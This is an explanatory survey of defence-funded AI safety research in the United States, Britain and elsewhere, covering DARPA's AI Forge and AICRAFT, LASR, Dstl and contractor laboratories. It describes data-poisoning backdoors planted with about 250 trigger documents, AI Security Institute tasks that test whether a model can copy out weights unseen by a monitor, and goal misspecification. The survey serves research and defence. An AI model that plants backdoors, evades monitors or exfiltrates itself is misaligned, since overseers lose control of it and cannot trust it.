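The first control challenge, on what DARPA calls verifiable steerability, deals most directly with alignment. It describes two ways a system can end up with the wrong goal. One is goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people wanted, as with the robot that steals a prescription drug because its reward depends on speed.

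The other is goal misgeneralisation, which DARPA describes as a learned capability that works in training and fails catastrophically in a new situation. Alignment researchers usually use the term differently, to describe a system that remains capable in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

The difference matters because of the remedy DARPA has in mind, which is a model that recognises the limits of its competence and stops to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. A simple version of the rule would be:

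ask if p × C > d

Here p is the model's estimate of the probability that it is about to make a mistake, C is the harm the mistake would do and d is the harm done by waiting for an answer. Suppose a mistaken strike is 1,000 times as harmful as a delay, so that C is 1,000 and d is 1. A model that estimates its chance of error at 2% should ask, because 0.02 × 1,000 is 20, which is more than d. A model that estimates it at 0.01% should go ahead, because 0.0001 × 1,000 is 0.1, which is less than d. Two models might give these different estimates for the same snow-covered bus, so the rule is only as reliable as the estimate of p. This is presumably why DARPA wants measures of uncertainty built into the model, with evidence that they work.

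Better uncertainty estimates would help with a model facing a task it can't handle. They would help less with a model that has learned the wrong goal, since it may be confident, and correct, about how to achieve that goal. That model would also need to be uncertain about what its operators want. DARPA's question covers deferring when goals or constraints change, so a research team could work on this problem, but it could also answer much of the challenge just by improving uncertainty estimates.

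Speed is another difficulty. The same agenda lists "executing actions at a pace that exceeds traditional human oversight" among the needs of national security. When nobody can answer in time, d is large, so under the rule the model asks less often. DARPA would have the model pause only when the stakes are high, but in combat the most rushed decisions may also have the highest stakes.

### Checking work beyond human expertise

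The challenge on scientific discovery is the most forward-looking. DARPA expects AI systems to surpass human experts in some scientific fields and asks how people could then tell whether the systems' results are right. Some results are easier to check than to produce. For example, software can run a program or verify a formal proof line by line. Judgements about which experiments are worth doing are harder to check, because the evidence may take years to arrive and experts may still disagree about it.

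DARPA suggests combining structured expert advice with AI-assisted evaluation and automated judges, and wants ways to test whether the judges are reliable. Safety researchers call the general problem of supervising AI on tasks too difficult for people to assess unaided "scalable oversight". An automated judge helps only if it catches errors made by the system it evaluates, and two models with similar training may well make the same errors.

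### The second cycle

DARPA planned from the start to revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, outlines the next set in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new agenda has nine challenges instead of fifteen and adds a fourth thrust, on assurance.

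Most of the assurance thrust comes from other parts of the first agenda, where the question about scientific work beyond human expertise was under interpretability and mission assurance was under control. The revised version of mission assurance puts more weight on whether trust in a system is still justified after conditions change. Steerability, causal explanation and adaptive attackers remain. Continual learning and automated explanation no longer have their own challenges, though proposals on them might fit under the broader titles.

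The clearest addition is a challenge entitled "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation". In the first agenda, a rogue "AI scientist" was only one example within the challenge on limiting agents' actions. The new title could include AI systems that do AI research and so help build their successors, which is a central concern in AI safety, but it could also mean software that runs chemistry experiments.

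Questions that once seemed long-term may have become more immediate, which could explain DARPA's apparent move towards them. In slides from August 2026, Marge lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, as a feature of Anthropic and OpenAI models released that February, which would make autonomous AI research a current problem. Much of the rest of the new agenda uses deployment terms such as "mission integrity" and "authorized bounds".

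Each project lasts only one year. A team can make progress on a long-term question in that time, but it is hard to base a doctorate on an agenda that changes twice a year.

### How universities compete for projects

DARPA calls the research projects Project Ventures. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the selection process. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, issues the call for proposals and passes the responses to a governing council, which DARPA leads with NSF as co-lead. The council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day and chooses the winners. Riverside Research then negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, and at the end of the project the team demonstrates its results to the council.

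The main terms for the first cycle were:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may lead a proposal | US universities and military academies |
| Number of proposals | One per university, on one challenge |
| Principal investigator | A US citizen or permanent resident who gives the project at least 20% of their working time |
| Budget | Up to $1.5 million including overheads, with cloud computing costs listed separately |
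| Length | 12 months |
| Licence for results | Permissive open source, preferably Apache 2.0 |

Contractor-run defence laboratories may not take part, even as partners, so the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory presumably can't join, although the university itself can apply. Foreign researchers may join a team, and someone on an H-1B work visa may even be its technical lead. However, every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit identity documents and a written justification. In its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to restrict all key research staff to citizens and permanent residents, so the final rule seems looser.

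The limit of one proposal per university may strongly affect what gets studied. A university with both an alignment group and a computer security group has to choose between them. If all 129 institutions on GovSignals' list applied, each of the fifteen challenges would receive fewer than nine proposals on average.

DARPA will also fund far fewer projects than there are challenges. It expects to make "several" awards a year, and in June it gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more for each. Six projects at the first-cycle limit would cost $9 million, equal to 0.5% of the Department of Defense's 2024 budget request for AI. Free access to frontier models and computing power would add to the value of each award, perhaps substantially.

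AI companies also advise the programme. On Marge's organisation chart, they make up a scientific advisory board, alongside another board for national security. DARPA offers them more credibility in national security and a chance to help shape how future AI systems are verified. Their position is slightly odd, because good verification research might reveal flaws in their own models.

The rules are more open than those of many defence projects. The work has to qualify as fundamental research, and outsiders should be able to reuse the code. They may find it harder to repeat the experiments, because if a team studies a company's model through a cloud service, other researchers can check the result only while the company keeps that version available. DARPA also asked universities whether they could handle controlled unclassified or classified research. It may only have wanted to know what facilities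 they had, but the question does not rule out more restricted work later.

### AI Forge's progress by late 2026

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information and cites them on its programme page as proof of urgent national demand. They are weaker evidence than that, because a response was at most eight pages long and did not commit the university to anything.

In late August GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. Around the same time, its *AI Forge* described the first cycle as closed. The company later promised a schedule for the next cycle on 23 October. The next day, DARPA's programme page still listed no awards.

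By December 2026, AI Forge seems to have had a detailed agenda and many interested universities, but no publicly identified research project. A team that started in November 2026 would finish in late 2027, and DARPA should have revised the agenda at least once more by then.

### AICRAFT

AICRAFT is short for Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent. DARPA funds it as a "seedling", a small project to see whether an idea deserves more money. The contractor is AE Studio, a Los Angeles company of about 150 people that builds AI products for businesses and also does alignment research.

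The premise is that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them. AE Studio planned to choose six researchers and give each a team of its engineers for two weeks. Each researcher would receive a $1,000 stipend to set the direction and spend about two hours a week planning and reviewing the work. The engineers would put in at least 60 hours, and the researcher would get a report on the results. The most promising pilots could win a three-month extension, subject to a recommendation to DARPA.

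Applications closed on 27 March 2026. AE Studio, rather than DARPA, judged the 500-word abstracts that applicants submitted. The company wanted high-risk ideas in alignment, interpretability or control that would probably go untested otherwise. This fits its view, described in *We do alignment work on neglected approaches*, that because no one knows which ideas will solve alignment, it is better to try many unlikely ones than to concentrate on a few popular agendas.

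The arithmetic supports that argument, but only modestly. If each of six ideas had a 5% chance of being important, the chance that at least one was important would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The pilots would also have to show which idea it was. An idea can fail in two weeks because it is wrong, or because the engineers chose an unsuitable model or ran out of time. A quick test is more useful for ideas that make a precise prediction about today's models than for ideas about the behaviour of far more capable systems.

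AE Studio classes AICRAFT as 6.1 research, and the company's Mike Vaiana has stressed that it is not 6.2 or 6.3. The call for applications still set off an argument among AI safety researchers about working for the military. By May 2026 AE Studio was listing AICRAFT among its active research, but no results from the six pilots appear to be public. Vaiana has since announced another government-funded programme, with six researchers and two-week sprints. Its applicants must address one of six questions that AE Studio has chosen, whereas AICRAFT had no set topics. Someone in government evidently thought the format worth funding again, but this is not evidence that the first pilots found anything.

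AE Studio also called AICRAFT the first direct engagement between DARPA and the alignment research community, though in one place it qualified this as being to its knowledge. Taken broadly, the claim is wrong. DARPA supported work on teaching values to AI agents in 2016. Before AICRAFT, it had also started AI Forward, a trustworthy AI initiative that DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* describes as a successor to a campaign worth more than $2 billion. In January 2026, it brought frontier AI companies, some of which employ large alignment teams, to the AI Forge workshop. AE Studio also lists separate DARPA-funded work on detecting and removing hidden deceptive behaviour in language models, but does not date it.

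AICRAFT may be the first DARPA project to recruit alignment researchers as such, through an open call on a forum where they discuss their work. AE Studio hoped the project's success would persuade the government to invest much more in alignment. But AICRAFT did not lead to AI Forge, which the White House had ordered eight months before AICRAFT's applications closed.

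## What do defence laboratories outside the United States do?

In Britain, the AI Security Institute, part of the civilian Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does most of the public work on whether AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them. In the United States, a defence agency, DARPA, now funds research on that question. British defence scientists concentrate on whether a given system is reliable and hard to attack.

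### Britain's defence laboratory

The UK Ministry of Defence's science organisation is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). It dates from 2001 and employs around 4,800 people, according to Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*. Unlike DARPA, it has its own laboratories, though it also hires universities and companies when it can. In 2025 the ministry put Dstl in the same group as the organisation that buys the armed forces' equipment, according to techUK's *2025 the year in defence*. The change probably favours research that leads to equipment.

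Dstl's *AI and data science* lists nine areas of work, none of which is alignment. The closest to safety are AI vulnerabilities, testing and evaluation, and "human machine teaming" (how people and AI systems work together).

Many of the projects that Dstl describes are military trials. In a 2021 NATO exercise, the crews of two British warships used AI software to detect a supersonic missile threat earlier and recommend responses. Dstl and the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested a shared set of AI tools on uncrewed vehicles, and checked that the AI was robust and that its users understood its limitations. DARPA's Explainable AI programme had shown how badly users can misunderstand a system. In the TORVICE trial in Australia, robotic vehicles from Britain, Australia and the United States carried out missions such as scouting a route while under attack, so that researchers could see how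 well the AI performed.

Defence laboratories outside the United States work mostly on assurance. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short introduction for non-specialists, distinguishes confidence in an algorithm from confidence in the whole system built around it, and adds that even a trustworthy system needs some supervision. Dstl also helped fund assurance work at Advai, a small company. The UK government's *How DASA and Dstl funding helped Advai become an AI Safety Leader* describes physical patches that degrade computer vision and a system that automatically retrains AI models in the field. Automatic retraining is useful when conditions change, but the retrained model is not exactly the one that testers approved.

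Some of Dstl's work is more basic. In 2022 it set up a research centre with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science. According to Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence*, the money came through the ministry's chief scientific adviser. AIwire's *UK's MoD Launches 'Defence Centre for AI Research'* (2022) lists learning from small amounts of data, war gaming and the limits of AI models among its topics. Only the research on limits is plainly about safety. Learning from less data would mainly make AI more capable.

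### Theory for AI security

The Alan Turing Institute asked more fundamental questions in its call for proposals on AI security, the *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024). It wanted a theorist to lead each project because it considered analytical solutions more strategically valuable than experimental results. It also encouraged teams to report dead ends, which academics tend to leave out of their papers.

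Several of the questions would interest an alignment researcher. One is whether anyone can tell from a model's behaviour alone that an attacker has altered its weights. Another is whether a model is more secure during some periods of training, and whether developers could aim for those periods. A third is whether developers can build safeguards into the learning algorithm instead of adding them after training.

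Another question was whether a model's stability is a good measure of trust. A common way to define stability uses a number called a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. Let g(x) be the gap between a recogniser's score for its chosen label and its score for the runner-up on image x. The gap is stable if, for any altered image x′,

|g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

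The label can change only if the gap falls to zero, so no alteration smaller than g(x) ÷ L can change it. If "bus" leads "armoured vehicle" by 3 points and L is 2, no alteration smaller than 1.5 units can change the label.

This guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but the values of L that mathematicians can prove for large networks are often so high that the guaranteed distance is tiny. A recogniser can also be very stable and still be wrong, for example if it confidently labels a snow-covered bus as an armoured vehicle.

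The projects were small, at £50,000 to £200,000 each, and were to last three to six months, which is little time to develop new theory, although teams could propose an extension of up to a year. The wider programme was also meant to produce "deployable machine learning solutions", a goal somewhat at odds with a preference for theorists.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

In November 2024 a British minister announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference on cyber defence, speaking of a "new AI arms race" (LASR, 2024). LASR is a partnership between government, universities and industry. ADS's *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference* gives its first round of government funding as £8.22 million and lists among its partners the defence laboratory Dstl, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the Turing Institute, the AI Safety Institute (now the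 AI Security Institute), the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* leaves Dstl out of its partner list, so Dstl's part in LASR may be modest.

LASR aims to strengthen national security and defence "while supporting commercial advantage", according to its *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*. Plexal, an innovation company, runs LASR's work with industry.

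LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* sets out three areas of work: supply chain security, which deals with dangers hidden in third-party models and software; infrastructure security, which deals with the computers and networks that AI runs on; and the security of AI agents. LASR's *Agentic AI Security Programme* (2025), supported by the networking company Cisco and the government, addressed systems that make decisions with little human oversight.

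Most of this is AI security in the usual sense, but some of it should also help when an agent goes wrong without an attacker. An agent that has no permission to delete files can't delete them, whether an intruder orders it to or it misunderstands its task.

### How many poisoned documents are enough?

One published experiment, not necessarily a LASR project, shows what LASR's partner institutions can do together. Researchers from the AI Security Institute, the Turing Institute, Oxford, ETH Zurich and the AI company Anthropic studied how much training data an attacker has to corrupt to plant a backdoor in a language model. Earlier researchers had assumed a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. On that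 assumption, larger models would be harder to attack.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

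They measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. With 250, the rise was over 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. A third backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, weakened only slowly with further training on clean data. The largest model was small by the standards of 2026, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, so the figure of 250 may not hold for subtler attacks on bigger models. Still, the result suggests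 that scale does not dilute the problem, which matters to armed forces that buy models trained on the public web.

### The civilian institute and its defence partners

The AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the institute's work would not change. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute's scientists work with Dstl to assess the "dual-use" scientific abilities of advanced AI, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. An obvious example is knowledge that would help someone make a chemical weapon. Dstl has expertise in this area that a new civilian body would struggle to build.

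The AI Security Institute works with LASR and the National Cyber Security Centre to study how criminals or hostile states might use AI in cyberattacks. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes the method. The partners first identify attacks that could do serious harm. Researchers then work out what abilities an AI model would need to make each attack possible, and how much expertise its user would need, and build tests for those abilities. When it published the agenda, the institute had more than 80 automated cyber tests. It also had experts question models at length, because automated tests often underestimate what a model can do.

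The institute's research on loss of control is closer to alignment. One team wrote 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. One task requires the system to copy out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another model detecting it. Success would show that a system could escape, but not that it would try to. The team also studies how likely models are to take such actions. This research passes the capability test more clearly than anything on Dstl's list.

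The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticises the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. Ministers described the partnership more narrowly, as a joint assessment of risks. But assessing risks is hard to separate from exploring military uses, because a defence laboratory that tests how well a model does chemistry also learns something about how its own side could use the model.

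Civilian research is not always open either. The AI Security Institute says that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives, and its agenda leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science.

### The Alignment Project

The institute's largest public contribution to alignment research is a fund called the Alignment Project. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By the end of its first round, the fund had grown to over £27 million for more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The total is more than three times LASR's first round of government funding, although secret spending could change the comparison.

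The Alignment Project names sixteen funders, and none of them is a defence ministry or a defence laboratory.

| Type of funder | Names |
|---|---|
| British public bodies | AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency |
| Canadian research bodies | Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research |
| Australian government | The industry department's AI Safety Institute |
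| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic |
| Philanthropic funders and investors | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

A state body runs the fund, but some of the money is private. OpenAI alone gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. A fund that excludes defence can still have sponsors with their own interests, since AI companies gain if research makes their products easier to trust.

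The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and then chose 60.

The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study the rules and incentives around AI systems. One of their questions is what happens when designers choose what a system remembers and forgets, which is impossible with a human employee. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers find good models, but nobody can predict which of many possible models they will find. The Stanford method is designed to follow a known probability distribution, and the team will examine whether this lets them steer training away from misaligned solutions. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is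 building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read.

These three projects are among the most fundamental in alignment research, and none needs a military application to justify it. Civilian funding can also end, however. The institute at first planned to open another round in the summer, but the Alignment Project later closed to applications and said a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely.

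### France, Singapore, Australia and NATO

France created its defence AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024 to develop AI for the armed forces and speed up its use. A separate national institute, INESIA, which the government set up in early 2025, is responsible for evaluating advanced models. INESIA links existing public bodies, and the Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, helps steer it. France has therefore put this work closer to its security officials than Britain has, but still outside the armed forces.

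Singapore also separates its defence laboratory from its AI safety institute. DSO National Laboratories does research for the defence ministry, which declared in 2021 that military AI should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. The AI safety institute is at Nanyang Technological University, which is civilian.

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021. It offers tools, including a checklist and a risk matrix, to help project teams find ethical problems before a system enters service. This work is closer to assurance than to fundamental research. Australia's contribution to the Alignment Project comes from its industry department.

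Scientists from NATO countries meet in research groups under the alliance's Science and Technology Organization, and their governments pay for most of the work. One group has studied "meaningful human control", or what it takes for a person to be in charge of an AI system and not just present when it acts. This research overlaps with DARPA's work on when a system should stop and ask, but it starts with the human operator, who may be tired, rushed or too trusting.

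### China

The National University of Defense Technology belongs to the People's Liberation Army, but its computer scientists publish openly. Their topics include adversarial examples, the subject of DARPA's GARD programme.

Chinese military writers also discuss whether commanders can trust AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The articles describe a range of technical obstacles to military AI, including doubts about whether the systems are trustworthy. They suggest that Chinese officers are not indifferent to the risks, but they are weaker evidence of what the army does about them, because experts who publicly list a military's shortcomings may be arguing for a bigger budget.

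None of this shows what China studies in secret. An open paper on defending against adversarial examples shows that the researchers can do such work, but not that engineers have built the defence into a weapon. A lack of papers on a subject proves little, because the army could have classified the work or never started it. Chinese analysts face the same limits when they use DARPA's publications to learn about the United States.

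### Why alignment research is often civilian

British ministers' two main reasons for the Alignment Project were that alignment would remove a barrier to using AI across the economy and that the problem needed international cooperation. Both reasons favour a civilian sponsor. A defence ministry would find it hard to run a fund with foreign governments among its backers and applicants from 42 countries. Even AI Forge, which is open by defence standards, requires a US citizen or permanent resident to lead each project. The most advanced models are also commercial products that the public uses, so their failures are not mainly a military problem.

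The drawback is that the researchers are further from military problems. Dstl's staff have seen AI systems in use on warships and in army exercises, which a university researcher may never see. The institute's published work with Dstl is mainly about the dangers of frontier models, such as giving help with weapons, so it is unclear how much alignment researchers learn about how military systems behave.

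Civilian bodies seem to have an advantage in hiring. The AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. However, its large computing resources and priority access to leading models may have attracted them more than its civilian status. Defence laboratories can still use whatever these researchers publish, but alignment researchers can't see defence laboratories' records of failed trials.

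## What part do contractor laboratories play?

Many of the people who run US defence trials work for universities, nonprofit organisations or companies rather than the government. Their laboratories do research for the armed forces under contract.

The use of contractor laboratories grew out of the Second World War, when the government needed scientists quickly but its rules on pay and hiring made them hard to recruit. Contractors were free of many of those rules. According to MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that runs several of the resulting centres, Cold War officials wanted research that depended on neither the marketplace nor the civil service. The reasons have changed little. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* explains that these centres are deliberately kept outside government so they can attract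 and keep experts whom the department cannot recruit in sufficient numbers.

### How the laboratories differ

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is a contractor-run centre that meets long-term needs better than government staff or ordinary contractors could. Gallo (2026) counts 41 of them in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The Department of Defense sponsors ten, including Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which helped to evaluate TrojAI's detectors. The Department of Energy sponsors sixteen, usually called national laboratories, including the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore. The 41 centres spent $31.3 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2025, including $7.1 billion from the Department of Defense, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally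 financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*.

A university-affiliated research centre (UARC) is similar, but it must belong to a university and include education in its mission. The Department of Defense has fifteen. One of the oldest is the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), founded in 1942.

| | Defence FFRDC | UARC | National laboratory | Ordinary company |
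|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A university or nonprofit | A university | A university, nonprofit or company | Its owners |
| Pay | Outside civil service scales | Outside civil service scales | Outside civil service scales | Set by the company |
| Conflicts of interest | May not compete with firms for federal research contracts | Must avoid conflicts, but may compete more freely | Same rule as a defence FFRDC | Handled contract by contract |
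| Access to secrets | Can include rival suppliers' confidential data | Can include sensitive government data | Can include rival suppliers' confidential data | Whatever a contract provides |
| Publication | Sponsor often reviews papers first | Depends on the contract | Sponsor often reviews papers first | Contract and trade secrecy can both prevent it |

The restrictions on FFRDCs follow from their privileges. A laboratory that can read several companies' confidential designs would have an unfair advantage if it bid against them. The ban does not extend to an FFRDC's parent organisation, so the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) can bid for research contracts that its Lincoln Laboratory cannot.

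Freedom to publish depends partly on where the work is done. Under the Department of Defense's 2008 memo on contracted fundamental research, basic research (6.1) normally counts as fundamental whether a university or a company does it. Applied research (6.2) counts only if it is done on a university campus. A professor who studies why image recognisers fail in snow could lose the presumption of free publication by moving a 6.2 project from campus to a contractor laboratory, even if the experiments stayed the same.

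### From a question to a delivered system

A DARPA programme manager who wants to study why recognisers fail in unfamiliar conditions, and whether the failure gets worse as models become more capable, first has to persuade the agency. The manager does this by answering questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the 1970s, drew up. The questions cover what the project is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new, who will care, what it will cost and what "exams" will show whether it worked. DARPA also tells applicants for its Young Faculty Award to read them.

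These are sensible questions, but they favour research that someone can grade on a schedule. The manager can test whether software detects unfamiliar images. It is harder to test research on how future models will fail, because those models do not exist yet, so that half of the question may be dropped before any researcher hears of it.

Next the agency publishes a call for proposals, which it can still change while applicants are writing. DARPA's *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026), a call on a different subject, came out on 25 February and was amended on 27 March. A call usually divides the problem into technical areas, and a team whose idea falls between two areas has to fit it into one.

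Reviewers then choose among the proposals. For fundamental research, the Department of War carries out its security review after the scientific selection but before the award, so a team chosen on merit can still be refused the money. The department must also check every year that nobody on the project has joined a foreign talent recruitment programme that US law defines as malign. The contract sets out the winning proposal as a list of tasks, dates and deliverables.

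A separate team usually does the testing. Government laboratories, FFRDCs and UARCs are natural choices because they have less to gain from the result than a company that hopes to sell the product. In TrojAI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the testing. Independent testing makes it hard for teams to exaggerate their results, but they also start optimizing for the test score, as they did in TrojAI.

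The biggest loss may come at a milestone, when the manager decides which teams continue. Suppose the target is to catch 90% of the recogniser's errors with false alarms on no more than 5% of correct answers. One team catches 92% with 4% false alarms, using a method it can't explain. Another catches only 70% but has found out why the errors happen. If the manager applies the target strictly, the first team continues and the second has to stop with the original question half answered.

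When the work ends, the agency tries to hand the result to a military service or company that will maintain it. The new owner wants software that works with a particular camera, and has little reason to pay for a general theory of recognisers.

A manager can prevent this narrowing by keeping the second team, adding a technical area or paying for a theoretical study outside the main competition. TrojAI's managers changed its tests as the programme went on. Sometimes, too, a narrower question is the only one that researchers know how to answer. But a DARPA manager who can protect a fundamental question typically stays for only a few years, and a successor may care less about it.

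### What the laboratories have published

Contractor laboratories have recently published safety work on explanation, interpretability and red-teaming. It's mostly about present-day systems, and some of it is argument rather than experiment.

*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025), a paper from Lincoln Laboratory, takes up a problem familiar from DARPA's Explainable AI programme, in which users misunderstand a system despite its explanations. Researchers increasingly use language models to turn technical explanations into ordinary prose. The paper warns that fluent prose may make users trust a system more without helping them understand it. It proposes using the language model as a devil's advocate to point out other interpretations, gaps in the training data and cases where the system's reasoning might fail.

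For example, a recogniser might label a vehicle as armoured mainly because of its outline. A translating model would give the operator this reason in a clear sentence. A devil's advocate would add a warning that snow can change an outline and that few of the training images showed snow. The idea is good, but this is a position paper, so it doesn't establish that operators make better decisions with such a critic. The critic might also be wrong, or produce so many warnings that operators learn to ignore it.

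Lincoln staff have also worked with students on the shape of a language model's internal activity. Harvey Mudd College's *Using Topology to Characterize and Interpret Large AI Models* describes a project that applied topological data analysis to attention maps, which record how much a model draws on each word when it processes another. An analyst turns a map into a network by linking two words if the attention between them exceeds a threshold, then gradually lowers the threshold and records when clusters merge and when loops appear or fill in. Clusters and loops that last over a wide range of thresholds are less likely to be noise.

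The students looked at how these shapes change when someone alters the text to mislead the model, and tried to find linguistic meanings for the shapes. If deceptive inputs changed the shapes in a consistent way, a monitor could look for that change without knowing the attack in advance. Finding linguistic meanings is probably harder, since a loop in an attention map has no obvious meaning.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has worked on sparse autoencoders, one of the tools that TrojAI's evaluators tried without success. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's internal activity, x, as a sum:

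x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction in the model's activity that may correspond to a concept, and each f is the strength of that concept for a particular input. Training pushes most f values to zero, so each input involves only a few concepts. A researcher can then raise or lower one f and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Livermore's researchers and their collaborators found that many of the learned features were hard to interpret, had little effect on the model when changed, or both. Concepts that users wanted were often missing. The team's version removes the least useful features and adds some for concepts the user has named.

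This makes the tool more useful to a scientist who knows what to look for than to a buyer checking for a hidden backdoor, since a buyer who could name the trigger would already have solved most of the problem. The missing concepts may be one reason TrojAI's evaluators found no feature for the backdoor, though their models and tests were different.

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute has concentrated on security. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of the red-teaming that cybersecurity staff already do. Cyber teams have long imitated realistic attackers under agreed rules, but they have to learn that an AI system can fail in unfamiliar ways and that its flaws often can't be patched like ordinary software. The argument is persuasive for systems with human attackers. It applies less to a model that causes harm on its own, because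 a red team normally starts by asking what an adversary wants.

Johns Hopkins APL's *Robust and Resilient AI* describes the laboratory's research on systems that take account of risk and their own uncertainty. A simple example shows why averages can mislead. Action A always scores 8. Action B scores 10 in 95 cases out of 100 and −20 in the other five, so its average is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. A system that maximises its average score chooses B. One that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may choose A, which most people would want if −20 stood for a lost aircraft. Comparing the actions this way depends on knowing how often the bad cases happen.

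Argonne, a mainly civilian national laboratory near Chicago, has considered language models in science. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) includes case studies that draw on specialist scientists' knowledge. Large laboratories are well placed for this because an AI researcher can ask a chemist who works there whether a model's advice is dangerous.

Most of this work should apply to more than one weapon, and outsiders can read it. Little of it deals with systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. The open papers may not be typical of the laboratories' research, though, because staff there also do classified work.

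### What long contracts buy

A government agency can renew an FFRDC's contract every five years for decades, and the contract for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory dates from 1964. This gives a laboratory time to build test facilities, get security clearances for its staff and learn how its sponsor's systems fail. Companies have less reason to commit for that long. Eric Snelgrove, who contributed to a Ronald Reagan Institute report, told Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) that private investors would probably not pay for a 20-year project. He was discussing the armed services' own laboratories, but the point applies to contractor laboratories too.

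It applies less well to AI safety, because private companies already spend heavily on alignment research and the models they study may be obsolete in a year. A laboratory's lasting advantage is more likely to be its records of failures, its test ranges and its trusted access to military systems.

The facilities are not always in good condition. In June 2026 the Pentagon's research office published a review, based on visits to 30 sites, that also covered government laboratories. *OUSW(R&E) Publishes Findings, Recommendations on DOW R&D Reform* (Bennet, 2026) quotes the review's leader, Joseph Jewell, as calling the research infrastructure "fundamentally sound". But according to Defense News' *The Pentagon's research infrastructure is deteriorating, study finds* (2026), major construction projects are repeatedly delayed because the armed services spend the money on more urgent needs. This is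 a serious problem for wind tunnels and test ranges, but less so for research on language models that is done through a cloud service.

Critics also say that long contracts protect laboratories from competition. The Defense Business Board, which advises the department, concluded in 2016 that companies could provide most of the technical services once available only from an FFRDC. It still saw good reasons to use FFRDCs for some work, including their access to confidential data and long experience. The Reagan Institute report recommends auditing the Pentagon's laboratories to make sure they are not developing what companies already sell.

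The Department of Energy has held competitions to run its laboratories. It estimated in 2009 that a competition for one laboratory took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. It found that in most cases the new operators did no better overall than the old ones. In 2018 it replaced the operator of Los Alamos after safety problems, but the winning partnership included the University of California, which had been part of the previous management. These competitions were for whole laboratories, so they are weak evidence of whether competition would improve a single safety project.

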